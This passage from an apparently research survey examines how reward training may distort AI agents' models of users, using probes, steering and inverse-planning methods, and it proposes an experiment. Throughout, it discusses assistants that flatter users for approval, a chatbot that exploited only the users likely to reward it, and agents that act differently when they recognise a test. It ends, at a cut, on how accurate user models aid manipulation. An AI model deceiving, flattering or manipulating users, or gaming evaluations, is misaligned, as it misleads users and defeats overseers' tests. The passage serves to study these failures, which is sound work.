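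A reference agent whose job was to correct misunderstandings would act differently in the two cases, and the score would fall. The choice of reference agent therefore determines which errors count, much as the choice of test functions does. This choice also affected the results in the shop. Huang and colleagues took the tasks an agent had completed in the real shop and measured the share it could still complete by planning in the simulator and then repeating the same actions in the real shop. For their smallest agent, this share rose from 0.345 to 0.483 with the main reference agent and to 0.379 with another, but did not rise with a third.

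Training on the behaviour score did not make the simulators less accurate overall. The share of predictions exactly matching the real text rose in three of four settings and fell from 77.4% to 76.0% in the other. However, the simulators had already been trained on a prediction loss, and the later training penalised them for moving far from that starting point. Exact matches also don't show whether the remaining errors had shifted towards things the agent ignores.

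### Inferring beliefs from choices

When engineers can't query an agent's model, they can ask what beliefs would make its choices sensible. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) presents such a method for people. For example, a player who keeps crashing a simulated spacecraft may be steering sensibly given how they think its physics work.

The method assumes that a person mostly picks the actions they expect to work best:

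$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto e^{Q(s,a)},\qquad Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim \hat T}\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

Here $\hat T$ is what the person believes about the effects of their actions, and $V(s')=\log\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s',a')}$ is the value they expect from the next state. The algorithm takes the rewards $R$ as input and searches for the $\hat T$ that makes the recorded actions most probable.

Data from a single task may not be enough, because the search can return a model in which every action leads to the best possible outcome for that task. Reddy and colleagues therefore used several tasks with different rewards, since one set of beliefs has to explain the choices in all of them. They also tried restricting the beliefs to outcomes that are possible in reality.

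Twelve people played Lunar Lander with nine different landing sites. The physics that best explained their choices ran more slowly than the real game, which fits the observation that they seemed to underestimate gravity. Reddy and colleagues then built an assistant that inferred where a player expected to go and steered the craft there. Players landed more often and crashed less with its help, which suggests the inferred beliefs were roughly right. However, the assistant also slowed the craft by 30%, which might have helped players whatever they believed.

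For an assistant that gives one answer, the method reduces to a simple formula. If $\sigma$ measures how random its choices are, then

$$\log\frac{\pi(\text{flatter})}{\pi(\text{be honest})}=\frac{\hat\Delta_f}{\sigma}$$

where $\hat\Delta_f$ is the effect that the assistant believes flattery has on its goal $f$. This is the measure used earlier to define a model tuned for influence. Choices of this kind reveal only differences, as Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain in general terms. An assistant that believes flattery informs 100% of users and honesty 90% will choose exactly like one that believes the figures are 20% and 10%. Either-or bets on the number of users affected, as described earlier, can recover the levels.

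### Two flattering assistants

Suppose two assistants have learned to satisfy users. The mistaken assistant predicts that flattery leaves slightly more people informed. The indifferent assistant correctly predicts that flattery misleads most people, but its reward gives it no incentive to avoid this. Both correctly predict that flattery raises satisfaction by 0.3, so they act alike, and with $\sigma=0.1$ each flatters 95% of users.

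Engineers then ask both assistants to inform users. The mistaken assistant still usually flatters them, because it thinks flattery informs people, while the indifferent assistant becomes honest.

Continued flattery could also come from a stubborn assistant that knows the truth but keeps seeking satisfaction whatever its instructions. Asking for the opposite result distinguishes it from the mistaken assistant. The table gives the share of users each assistant would flatter, using the earlier figures for flattery's effect on how informed users are: +0.10 according to the mistaken assistant's belief and −0.80 in reality.

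| Assistant | Asked to satisfy | Asked to inform | Asked to misinform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken | 95% | 73% | 27% |
| Indifferent | 95% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |
| Stubborn | 95% | 95% | 95% |

When asked to misinform people, the mistaken assistant usually tells the truth, which would be hard to explain if it had no false belief. Engineers could run this part with volunteers or ask the assistant which answer it would choose, but many chatbots would refuse to mislead anyone, even as a test.

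An assistant whose model leaves out whether users are informed is harder to identify. It can't calculate how its choices would affect this, so it might choose at random or fall back on satisfying people. In the second case, it would look exactly like the stubborn assistant.

### Explanations that choices can't rule out

The table assumes that each assistant pursues its goals competently. Without that assumption, an assistant could make the same choices as the mistaken one even though it knows that flattery misleads people, because it tends to do the opposite of what it is asked when a request is about informing them.

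This is a case of a general problem. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) use the term *planner* for whatever turns an agent's reward into its policy, including the agent's skill, biases and false beliefs. They prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. This holds because a planner can produce the same policy whatever the reward is. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't settle which reward and planner it has.

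Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour also fails to identify what the agent wants. The explanation that it wants nothing and follows a fixed habit is about as simple as any explanation can be. So is the explanation that it wants to perform exactly the actions it performs. Reversing both the reward and the planner, so that the agent wants the opposite and always picks its worst option, also adds almost nothing to an explanation's length. These results assume a reasonable programming language for measuring simplicity. The further claim that the explanation people would accept is more complex than these rests on informal arguments.

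Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring what people want requires assumptions that observation can't supply. Engineers are somewhat better placed with an artificial agent because they know how they trained it, and knowing the reward helps a great deal. For example, Rawat and Rust describe a study in which researchers could assume that professional tennis players wanted to win, and inferred the players' beliefs about how the direction of a serve affects the chance of winning.

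Estimating rewards and beliefs together is much harder. An assistant that believes flattery raises satisfaction by 0.6 would flatter exactly as often as one that believes it raises satisfaction by 0.3 but cares about satisfaction twice as much. In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) observe that truly high rewards and falsely optimistic beliefs can't be told apart without a further constraint. They add an assumption about how accurate the agent's model is, and a parameter sets the strength of that assumption. This helped them train simulated robots from expert demonstrations, but it is poorly suited to detecting distortion because a method that assumes accurate beliefs will tend to find them. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) also infers goals and beliefs together, and has to assume how likely each goal is and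 how the agent plans.

An agent may also end up with a goal that differs from its training reward. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that if an agent pursues an unknown substitute for its reward, and we assume nothing about how the two are related, its past behaviour does not narrow down what it might choose in a new environment.

Even an agent with a known goal and accurate beliefs about its training environment can be unpredictable elsewhere. In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical agent has learned exactly how two treatments affect patients' health and blood pressure. Doctors then give the patients another drug that fixes their blood pressure. One possible internal model implies that the first treatment will now help 20% of patients and the second 80%, while another implies 80% and 40%. Both fit everything the agent has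 seen and done, so observers can't tell from its behaviour which treatment it will prefer.

Some beliefs about people stay hidden for the same reason. One example is the belief that a decision would have turned out equally well for the same person if that person had belonged to another group, such as another race. Bellot and colleagues prove that any behaviour is compatible with an agent believing this.

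### When a test differs from ordinary use

An agent's behavior in a test may also be a poor guide to its behavior in normal use. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on user feedback encouraged harmful habits only in users whose descriptions suggested they would reward it, so a tester who seemed sensible would not have seen this behavior. Testers therefore need to resemble the full range of users, including the small groups that an agent can gain the most reward by treating differently.

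Asking a chatbot to inform people can also change which of its beliefs it uses. It may never consider that flattery misleads people while it is flattering someone for approval, and work this out only when a question raises the issue. The indifferent assistant's honesty shows that it can use the truth about flattery, but not that it does so in its ordinary replies.

With a separate world model, engineers can avoid part of this problem by freezing the model, replacing the planner's reward, and observing what the agent does, without telling the agent anything. A chatbot's goals and beliefs share the same weights, so the nearest equivalent is to train it on the new reward. That training could correct the false belief before anyone measured it.

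An agent that could recognise a test might give accurate predictions during it and act on different ones the rest of the time. Engineers can make tests harder to recognise by randomising a small share of ordinary replies and later quizzing the users who received them. This measures how the replies affect people, but engineers can't see the agent's predictions about those people unless they can read them from the network while it runs.

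## How can distortion be found inside a network?

Researchers can use a chatbot's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text, to read some of what it has inferred about its user. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers on the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The classifiers were right 94% to 98% of the time. But language models had played the users, and a later reanalysis found that a classifier given only the text does about as well.

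### Probes and steering

A linear probe for a yes-or-no trait computes

$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

where $h$ is the list of activations at one layer and one position in the text, and $\sigma$ converts any number to a probability. Researchers leave the network unchanged, adjust only $w$ and $b$ until $p$ matches the labels on some conversations, and then test the probe on others.

Steering changes the activations while the network runs:

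$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

The direction $v$ might be the probe's $w$, or the difference between the average activations for two kinds of user. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. If the chatbot treats the user differently after the change, the direction affects its behaviour.

A probe can find information in a network that the network never uses. For example, a probe might detect that a user was misled just because the assistant's activations carry traces of the user's wording, even though the assistant's reply doesn't depend on that information. Steering tests whether the network uses the information, but it can also push the network into states it would never reach by itself.

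Chen and colleagues trained separate probes for reading a model's representation of the user and for steering it. The reading probes used activations from after a prompt that asked the model about the user. The steering probes, called control probes, used activations from the end of the user's message and scored 91% to 96%. In a follow-up with several chatbots, *What Kind of User Are You?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), they steered the models' answers to 120 requests, which had the same effects as stating the user's traits in the prompt. As they gradually raised the socioeconomic status that a model represented, it suggested increasingly expensive products.

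Chen and colleagues also tested the 2024 study's probes on 19 real people. The readings were 78% accurate after six turns of conversation, and less accurate for women. Some wrong readings still matched how the chatbot treated the person, which suggests that the probes had detected the chatbot's mistaken representation of that person.

Other researchers have found false beliefs of this sort that come from stereotypes. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) found in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* that models infer users' demographics from names and occupations in stereotypical ways. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) found in *Reading Between the Prompts* that such inferences persisted for some groups even after users said they belonged to a different one, and that steering the model towards the stated identity largely corrected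 this. These distortions in the user model may well come from the text that the models first learned to predict, so they aren't evidence that reward causes distortion.

### How much the wording gives away

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a probe's score means little until we know how well the input alone predicts the answer. Let $T$ be the trait, $I$ everything the model received, and $O$ some simple part or description of it, such as counts of short strings of words and letters. Garg defines a *floor* and a *ceiling*:

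$$\rho_O^2=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T\mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)},\qquad \rho_I^2=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T\mid I)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}$$

The floor is the share of the variation in $T$ that the simple description can explain, and the ceiling is the share that the full input can explain. The gap between them is the *headroom*. A probe recovers this share of it:

$$\frac{\text{probe score}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

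Garg uses accuracy instead of explained variation for traits that fall into categories. The table compares Chen and colleagues' 2024 probes with text classifiers trained on the same synthetic conversations.

| Trait | Users' words alone | Words of the whole conversation | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
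| Education | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Every reading probe scores within the margin of error of the whole-conversation floor, and every control probe scores below that floor. For gender, the floor is only 0.08 below the ceiling of 1, and the reading probe closes about a quarter of that gap. The text classifiers relied partly on the style of the language model that played the user. When Garg trained them on conversations from GPT-3.5 and tested them on those from Llama-2-Chat, their accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90.

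The published scores therefore can't establish that the chatbot has a user model. Garg adds that they don't rule one out either, because the role-played users had been told to reveal their traits. The steering results separately suggest that chatbots use some representation of the user, but they don't show how accurate it is. The follow-up's probes also identified Reddit users' self-reported gender with 89.5% accuracy, but that score also needs a baseline, since people's wording may reveal their gender.

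Some probes easily outperform classifiers that see only the text. Garg reanalysed probes that separate true statements from false ones. After training on comparisons of numbers, the probes were 97% accurate on statements about Spanish translations, while a text classifier trained and tested in the same way was at chance. A probe for whether users are misled could be tested similarly, by training it on one subject and testing it on another where misled people use different words. Probes can also be compared with probes trained on the raw input, as *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) did for an agent that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban.

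The ceiling matters when researchers compare a model before and after training. Garg trained small networks to pool the results of several scientific studies, then tested them on noisier data. A probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The share of the headroom that the probe recovered rose slightly, from 78% to 82%, so the lower score didn't show that the representation had got worse. Something similar could happen with an assistant that has learned to flatter. Its users might reveal less of what they understand in their messages, which would lower a probe's score even if the assistant were still as good at judging their understanding.

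### Using the model's own answers as labels

A probe trained on the truth about users can also mask a model's false belief, because the probe may learn to correct the model's mistakes. A decoder fitted to predicted states can do the same. To find out what a model believes, researchers need labels that come from the model.

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, get these labels by asking. Their method has four steps:

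1. After each conversation, they ask the model multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, such as income, trust in AI and whether the user wants the truth or confirmation. They vary the wording and the order of the options, and average the probabilities the model gives to each answer. The result, $\mathbf{b}_a(c)$, is the model's stated belief about attribute $a$ after conversation $c$.
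2. They run the model on the conversation alone and take its activations $h$ at the last word of the text. A matrix $A$ compresses these into a *user vector* of 128 numbers, $v_{\text{user}}=Ah$, about a thirtieth of the original size.
3. A second copy of the same model gets one of the questions without the conversation. A matrix $B$ adds the user vector to its activations, $\tilde h=h_S+Bv_{\text{user}}$, where $h_S$ are the second copy's own activations.
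4. They adjust $A$ and $B$, and nothing else, until the second copy's answers match the stated beliefs from the first step. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities.

The second copy is not given the conversation, so all its information about the user has to come through the 128 numbers. Holmov and colleagues trained the matrices on 50,000 texts, a mixture of real chats and adversarial prompts.

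Beliefs are read with a linear probe trained on the user vector. They are changed by taking the difference between the average vectors for two answers, such as "low income" and "middle income", and adding it to the model's activations through $B$. The *flip rate* is the share of the model's answers that then change to the target. The table compares steering with the user vector, with the raw activations and with a random direction of the same size. The last two columns give the probes' scores on a scale where 1 is perfect and random vectors score 0.32.

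| Model | Flip rate, user vector | Flip rate, raw activations | Flip rate, random direction | Probe score, user vector | Probe score, raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% | 0.66 | 0.70 |

The compression loses little that a linear probe can read, and steering works much better through the user vector. Some of that advantage is expected, because training fitted $B$ to change answers to these same questions. Steering also changed the replies in a few examples of ordinary writing. When it shifted a model's belief about the user's income from middle to low, the model recommended cheaper travel. Holmov and colleagues also found that a model's beliefs about its user can affect whether it refuses a request.

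Steering was less precise than the 78% suggests. In Llama, an edit aimed at one attribute also flipped 37% of the answers about the other twelve. If researchers steered an assistant to believe that a user was misled and it stopped flattering that user, the edit might have worked because it also made the user seem dissatisfied.

Holmov and colleagues also trained probes on prompts in which users state their traits outright, such as not having much money. These probes scored 0.98 or more on similar prompts, but only 0.39 to 0.43 at reading the model's beliefs about users in natural conversations, where guessing would score 0.34. Even without Garg's objection, this makes artificial conversations a poor basis for studying what chatbots believe about real people.

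Since the targets are the model's own answers, the method can't show whether a belief is true, and the real chats came without reliable facts about their users to check it against. The method also assumes that the model's answers match how it represents its users. If training on approval taught a model to describe its users too favorably while still representing them accurately, the user vector would be fitted to the favorable descriptions.

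### Information that is present but unused

A network can represent the truth and act against it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, measured this in a maze with no people in it. A language model, gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. For each of 3,194 decisions, probes estimated the model's belief $\hat q(s)$ about where it was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The researchers inferred from the model's choices how much it valued each state, $g(s)$. The gap between belief and action is then

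$$R=\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\hat q}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\hat q}\big[g(T(s,a))\big]$$

where $a$ is the action the model took and $T(s,a)$ is the state it leads to. The gap is zero if no other action looks better given the model's own beliefs and values. For an assistant that is asked to inform people, believes that honesty informs 90% of them and flattery 10%, and flatters anyway, the gap is 0.8.

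The average gap was 0.47 when the model had to act without reasoning first and 0.27 after it reasoned, even though the probes' estimate of the state had become less certain. So the reasoning seems to have helped the model use the information it had when choosing an action. In three cases, the model's output correctly described a wall blocking its way, but the model moved into the wall anyway.

These figures depend on the accuracy of the inferred values, which predicted 29% of new actions before reasoning and 45% after it, with four actions to choose from. A large gap can mean that the researchers inferred the model's values incorrectly. Okcu and colleagues also tried to change the model's actions directly. Transplanting reasoning text from another decision worked well, but editing the activations gave them little control, so information that a probe reads easily may not determine what the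 agent does.

Steering sometimes helps a model use what it has already inferred about a user. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* reports that, in a small experiment with Llama-3.2 3B, steering towards the user's correct age group made the model better at acting on its own inference about age.

### Detecting motivated reasoning

When the chatbot that learned to exploit some of its users wrote out its reasoning, it almost always presented harmful replies as good for those users. Activations may better show what produced such a reply. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, tested this by asking three small models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If a model switched to the hinted answer, they counted its reasoning as motivated. They kept only cases where the reasoning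 didn't mention the hint.

Before a model had written a word, nonlinear probes could partly predict whether a hint would motivate its answer. Given one motivated case and one other case, the probes scored the motivated one higher 65% to 82% of the time, depending on the model, the questions and the kind of hint. On the narrower task of distinguishing motivated answers from those that just happened to agree with the hint, these early probes did about as well as GPT-5 nano, which had read all of the reasoning. Probes applied after the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano.

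A probe might reach such scores partly by recognising questions that the model finds hard, on which any hint would sway the model. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open whether the features their probes rely on cause the motivated reasoning. Their hints also came from the prompt, while a chatbot trained on approval has its motive built into its weights. To adapt the method, researchers could compare a chatbot's advice before and after reward training, label the cases where the advice changed in the rewarded direction, and train probes to detect them. These probes would identify replies that reward training had changed, but would not show whether the chatbot's representation of the user was also false.

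### What a probe cannot recover

If a network has discarded a fact, no probe can get it back. Activations are computed from the input, so by a result called the *data-processing inequality* they can't carry more information about a trait than the input does:

$$\mathrm{MI}(T;H)\le \mathrm{MI}(T;I)$$

MI is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, and $H$ stands for the activations. The same holds at each later stage of processing. If a network produces identical activations for an informed user and a misled one, any probe of those activations, however powerful, must give both users the same score. If half of the users with those activations are misled, the best estimate a probe can give for each of them is a 50% chance of being misled. Steering can make the network treat everyone as misled, but it can't reveal which users really are.

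A probe's failure is still weak evidence that a fact is gone, because the network may encode the fact in a form that the probe can't read. In Garg's reanalysis of a network trained on the board game Othello, a linear probe for whether each square was black, white or empty scored only 0.74, while one for whether the square belonged to the player about to move, to the opponent or to nobody scored 0.99. An assistant might similarly represent whether a user agrees with it, in which case a probe for whether the user is informed would find little.

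A fact that a probe doesn't find may also be somewhere else. In one of Mirtaheri and Belkin's tests, a probe identified the hinted answer 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning, only slightly more often than chance in the middle, and 95% of the time near the end. The model hadn't lost the hint, because a language model can look back at the earlier text. By contrast, an agent with only a fixed-size memory, like the Overcooked players studied by Mon-Williams and colleagues, loses whatever it leaves out of that memory unless it observes it again.

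A good case for omission would therefore need several kinds of probe, at many layers and positions, to all fail to beat the floor on conversations where the ceiling is high. The case would be stronger if the same probes succeeded on the model before reward training.

### A proposed experiment

None of this work compares true facts about people with a model's beliefs before and after reward training. The design proposed below does so, using the running example of honest and flattering answers.

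Researchers would recruit several hundred people and record what each already understands about a harmless topic and how much they like to be agreed with. Each person would ask a question and randomly receive either an honest or a flattering answer. They would then rate the answer and take a short quiz. The ratings would supply the test function "satisfied", and the quiz scores would supply "informed".

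The researchers would save a copy of an open chatbot before reward training. They would train one copy on ratings, one on quiz scores, and one only to predict the text of the same conversations. Every copy would process the same recorded conversations, up to the end of the answer, so differences between copies couldn't come from what users wrote.

For each copy, they would estimate the effect of flattery on whether people end up informed, in three ways:

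- **The truth** comes from the quiz.
- **The decodable belief** comes from the activations, with the model's own answers as labels. As a check on frankness, the researchers would fit a second probe to quiz results from honest conversations only, chosen so that satisfied people were no more likely to be informed than dissatisfied ones, and apply it to the flattering conversations.
- **The belief that drives action** comes from the answers the copy chooses when asked to inform people and when asked to misinform them. Steering the decodable belief should shift these choices if the two are the same.

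With the invented figures used before, the main possibilities would look like this:

| Pattern | Truth | Decodable belief | Belief that drives action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate belief, used | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| Accurate belief, unused | −0.80 | −0.80 | +0.10 |
| False belief | −0.80 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Omission | −0.80 | No better than the floor | Near 0, if it chooses at random |

A false belief in the copy trained on ratings wouldn't be enough to blame the reward, because people's understanding may simply be harder to predict than their satisfaction. The test is whether the errors move when the reward does. Let $e^{r}_{f}$ be the size of the error in the decodable belief about fact $f$ after training on reward $r$. Then

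$$D=\big(e^{\text{ratings}}_{\text{informed}}-e^{\text{ratings}}_{\text{satisfied}}\big)-\big(e^{\text{quiz}}_{\text{informed}}-e^{\text{quiz}}_{\text{satisfied}}\big)$$

Suppose the copy trained on ratings is off by 0.30 about who is informed and 0.05 about who is satisfied, and the copy trained on quiz scores is off by 0.08 and 0.20. Then $D$ is 0.25 + 0.12 = 0.37, and each copy is less accurate about the fact its reward doesn't measure. If one fact is equally hard for both copies, the difficulty cancels out and $D$ stays near zero. Comparing them with the copy trained only on prediction shows whether reward training added errors about the facts the reward doesn't measure or only removed errors about the facts it does.

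The reward training needs far more ratings and quiz scores than a few hundred people can give, but simulated users could supply them. The final measurements would still need real people, because simulated users tend to write their traits into the conversation, where a simple text classifier can find them.

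## Can training keep a model of people accurate, and would that make it safer?

If the proposed experiment showed that training on ratings gives a chatbot false beliefs about its users, engineers could add a prediction loss, stop reward from adjusting the world model, train on more varied goals, or give the model explicit variables for what people think and feel. These changes address different causes of distortion, but none of them stops an agent from using an accurate model to manipulate people.

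### Adding a prediction loss

A prediction loss corrects a false belief only if the model has to predict something that reveals the truth, and users' messages may not reveal it. Engineers could instead have the model predict users' scores on a short quiz, without making those scores part of the reward. A model that believed flattery always informs people would then be wrong about nine in ten flattered users.

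*PSM-WSM* (2026), a method for modelling social interaction, aims for a state that keeps everything in the history that helps predict the future. A model with such a state would record which user had been misled if misled users later behaved differently. It could still omit a misunderstanding that never affected anything in the data.

Many agents are trained with an extra loss for predicting their own encoding of the next observation, rather than the observation itself. Voelcker and colleagues explain that this gives a model something to learn before its value estimates are accurate, which helps when rewards are rare. In their tests, value-aware training was stable without the extra loss, but agents controlling a simulated humanoid needed it to achieve more than trivial performance. The loss can raise reward, but it doesn't preserve facts about people that the encoder drops.

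For models that predict a range of outcomes, Voelcker and colleagues used a loss that also accounts for variety. The model predicts a mean and a variance for each number in the next encoding, and the loss falls as the model gives more probability to the encoding that follows. If a person is equally likely to be delighted (encoded as 1) or furious (−1), the best prediction has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. This prediction captures how much the responses vary, but it treats indifference as the most likely response. The variance correction described earlier only removes an incentive to predict too little variety, whereas this loss rewards predicting the right amount.

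In a small model, prediction and value compete for capacity. The earlier model of honest answers, for example, can adjust only the probability of "satisfied and informed" and splits the rest equally among the other outcomes. Training on the value loss alone sets that probability to 0.4, and training on the prediction loss alone sets it to 0.5. Training on their sum, with a weight of 0.22 on prediction, gives 0.45. The model then predicts that 63% of users are satisfied and 63% are informed, when the true figures are 60% and 90%. Compared with training on value alone, its prediction is three points worse for whether users are satisfied and three points better for whether they are informed. A larger model could get both right but would need more computation.

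### Blocking reward and varying the goals

Engineers can also train the world model on prediction alone and use reward only for the policy, much as in Dreamer 4. For a chatbot, they could keep a copy of the base model to predict users and apply reward only to the copy that writes replies. Base models predicted people's moves in repeated games better than post-trained models, so the saved copy might predict users better in long conversations. It might do worse in simpler situations, where post-training improved predictions.

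This protects what the model has already learned, but running a second network takes extra computation. The protected model also gets no signal about which details matter for decisions, so objective mismatch returns. Engineers would still need to randomise some replies to get enough data about honest answers.

Training on more varied goals instead makes reward itself depend on more facts. If the assistant must inform users in some conversations and satisfy them in others, "informed" becomes a test function that the model has to get right. In the one-answer conversation, three well-chosen test functions determine every probability. Real people differ in many more ways, so designers must decide which facts matter and find a way to measure them. A click can record satisfaction and a quiz can measure understanding, but the effect of pension advice may take decades to appear. The best evidence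 that varied goals produce accurate models also comes from a simulated robot arm, not from people.

### World models with explicit mental states

Several groups have recently built world models with labelled variables for beliefs, desires, intentions or emotions. In *Cognitive World Model for Progressive BDI/E Trajectory Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model called CogWM to predict both a user's mental state and the user's next message. They used 150,454 user turns from everyday chats, emotional support, charity appeals and product recommendations. The table compares CogWM with GPT-5.5, with the model it was built from, and with a copy trained only to predict messages. Higher scores are better.

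| Model | Emotion accuracy | Similarity to labelled beliefs | Similarity to labelled intentions | Word overlap with real message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 36.4% | 0.474 | 0.442 | 0.237 |
| Original model | 28.1% | 0.384 | 0.416 | 0.196 |
| Trained on messages only | 12.2% | 0.285 | 0.264 | 0.427 |
| CogWM | 77.6% | 0.773 | 0.458 | 0.417 |

Training CogWM on mental states as well as messages made it only slightly less accurate on messages. A copy trained only on messages did badly on mental states, so learning to write like a user didn't teach it to report what the user felt or believed.

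However, the labels were inferred from the conversations, without asking the participants. An annotation procedure summarised each whole conversation and then assigned mental states to individual turns. When people checked the labels for beliefs, desires and intentions, precision was 0.77 and recall was 0.79. If a user hid their confusion, the label would probably miss it, and CogWM would learn the same mistake. GPT-5.5 was not trained on these labels, so unfamiliar labelling conventions may explain some of its deficit.

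Explicit variables can also omit the facts that matter most here. In *Dream to Chat*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues built a dialogue world model that predicts "user beliefs", defined as emotion, sentiment and intention, and used it to train a chatbot by reinforcement learning. None of those variables records whether the user's beliefs are true. *Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models* (2026) describes a model that lists several possible responses to an action, with a probability and expected outcome values for each. This makes it easier to see when the predicted responses are false or have too little variety, but the outcomes still have to include the person's understanding.

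A designer can also build a false assumption into such a model. *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (2026) uses a simulated user whose beliefs, desires and intentions can change only when a classifier labels the agent's message as an attempt to influence them. Questions and social remarks change only the user's emotions. If the classifier labeled a flattering remark as social, the simulated user's beliefs would not change, even if the same remark would change a real person's beliefs.

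Fei and Zhao (2026), in *Mental World Modeling*, tested whether explicit mental states improve predictions without any further training. Their system, MENTIS, prompts an existing language model to work through a scene in stages. It describes the physical situation and everyone's mental states, works out what one person can see and knows, and simulates the consequences of six possible actions. It then chooses the action that person is most likely to take. On 448 scenes, the average scores of eight language models, out of 100, were:

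| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 63.3 |
| Best of six reasoned answers by majority vote | 77.9 |
| MENTIS without mental states | 75.8 |
| Full MENTIS | 87.9 |
| People | 98.5 |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the gain over direct answers was largest in scenes about relations between people, at 26.4 points. Replacing the predicted consequences of actions with correct ones closed 3.5 points of the 7.8-point gap between the system and people, more than correcting any other stage. So the system was weakest at predicting how actions change a situation, including what the people in it think. An agent trying to influence people needs this ability most. *Beyond Large Language Models* (Wang, 2026) reports similar benefits from another explicit design, with gains of 28.7 points in predicting mental states and behaviour and 39.3 points over long sequences.

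MENTIS shows that language models hold information about people that direct questions don't bring out, but it doesn't show that training keeps this information accurate. Good predictions don't guarantee good mental variables either, a problem that Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026) warn about for many systems based on language models in *Textual Belief States for World Models*. For example, a network that can reread the conversation might predict the user's next message from the text and ignore its false entry for what the user believes.

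### Accuracy and inferring what people want

An accurate model of people helps an agent infer what they want from their actions. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how wrong the model can be before this inference fails. In this setting, the agent assumes that people follow a policy $\tilde\pi$, when they actually follow $\pi^*$. It observes their actions and estimates their true reward parameters $\theta^*$ by choosing the parameters $\tilde\theta$ that make those actions most probable under $\tilde\pi$.

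A tiny error in the model of the human can provably cause a large error in the estimate $\tilde\theta$. When actions are continuous, for any set of observed actions there is a human policy almost identical to the assumed one for which the squared error in $\tilde\theta$ is more than half the largest possible.

For example, suppose half of an assistant's users want honesty and half want comfort. Those who want comfort write "go easy on me" in one message in 1,000, and those who want honesty write it in one in 10,000. The assistant's model swaps these rates. Because the phrase is so rare, the model's predictions are still almost perfect, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence below 0.0015. But when a user writes it, the model puts the odds at ten to one that they want honesty, when the true odds are ten to one that they want comfort.

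The proof likewise changes the person's policy only around the actions that happen to be in the data. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan consider such a coincidence unlikely in practice, and they also give a condition under which the damage has a limit:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\big]\le\frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

The left-hand side averages over the sets of actions that people might produce, and the right-hand side averages the model's error over the situations they encounter. The condition, *strong log-concavity*, requires the log-probability of each action to curve downwards as the reward parameters move away from their best-fitting values, and $c$ measures how sharply. Roughly, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward for chocolate must never make them switch to vanilla. With $c=1$, an average divergence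 of 0.005 limits the typical error in the parameters to about 0.1, and halving that limit requires cutting the divergence to a quarter.

Many natural human biases met the condition in their experiments, although they also found a simple navigation problem where it fails. They collected Lunar Lander games from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity, and trained a policy to imitate them. The error in the inferred location of the landing pad fell as the assumed model moved from near-perfect play towards this human policy. That supports making human models more accurate, but a landing pad's position is much simpler than what someone wants from a conversation. The theorem also assumes that the data determine the reward uniquely. It limits the error in the reward parameters but not the resulting harm, because a new environment can magnify a small disagreement about reward.

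Distorted beliefs about what people understand could be especially damaging here. Suppose an assistant wrongly believes that the users it flatters still know the truth. When they rate a flattering answer highly, it will conclude that they prefer flattery even when they know the truth. With a more accurate model, it would recognise that most of these users don't know they were misled, so their ratings are weak evidence about whether they would choose to be misled.

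### How accuracy can help a manipulator

The same knowledge can make an agent more harmful if its reward favours manipulation. Return to the assistant that loses half a point, on average, for each satisfied user it misleads. Honesty is worth 0.55 and flattery 0.5, so it is honest with everyone. Now suppose that half of its users would notice being misled, which costs it a full point, and the other half would never notice, which costs it nothing. An assistant that learns to tell them apart can treat them differently:

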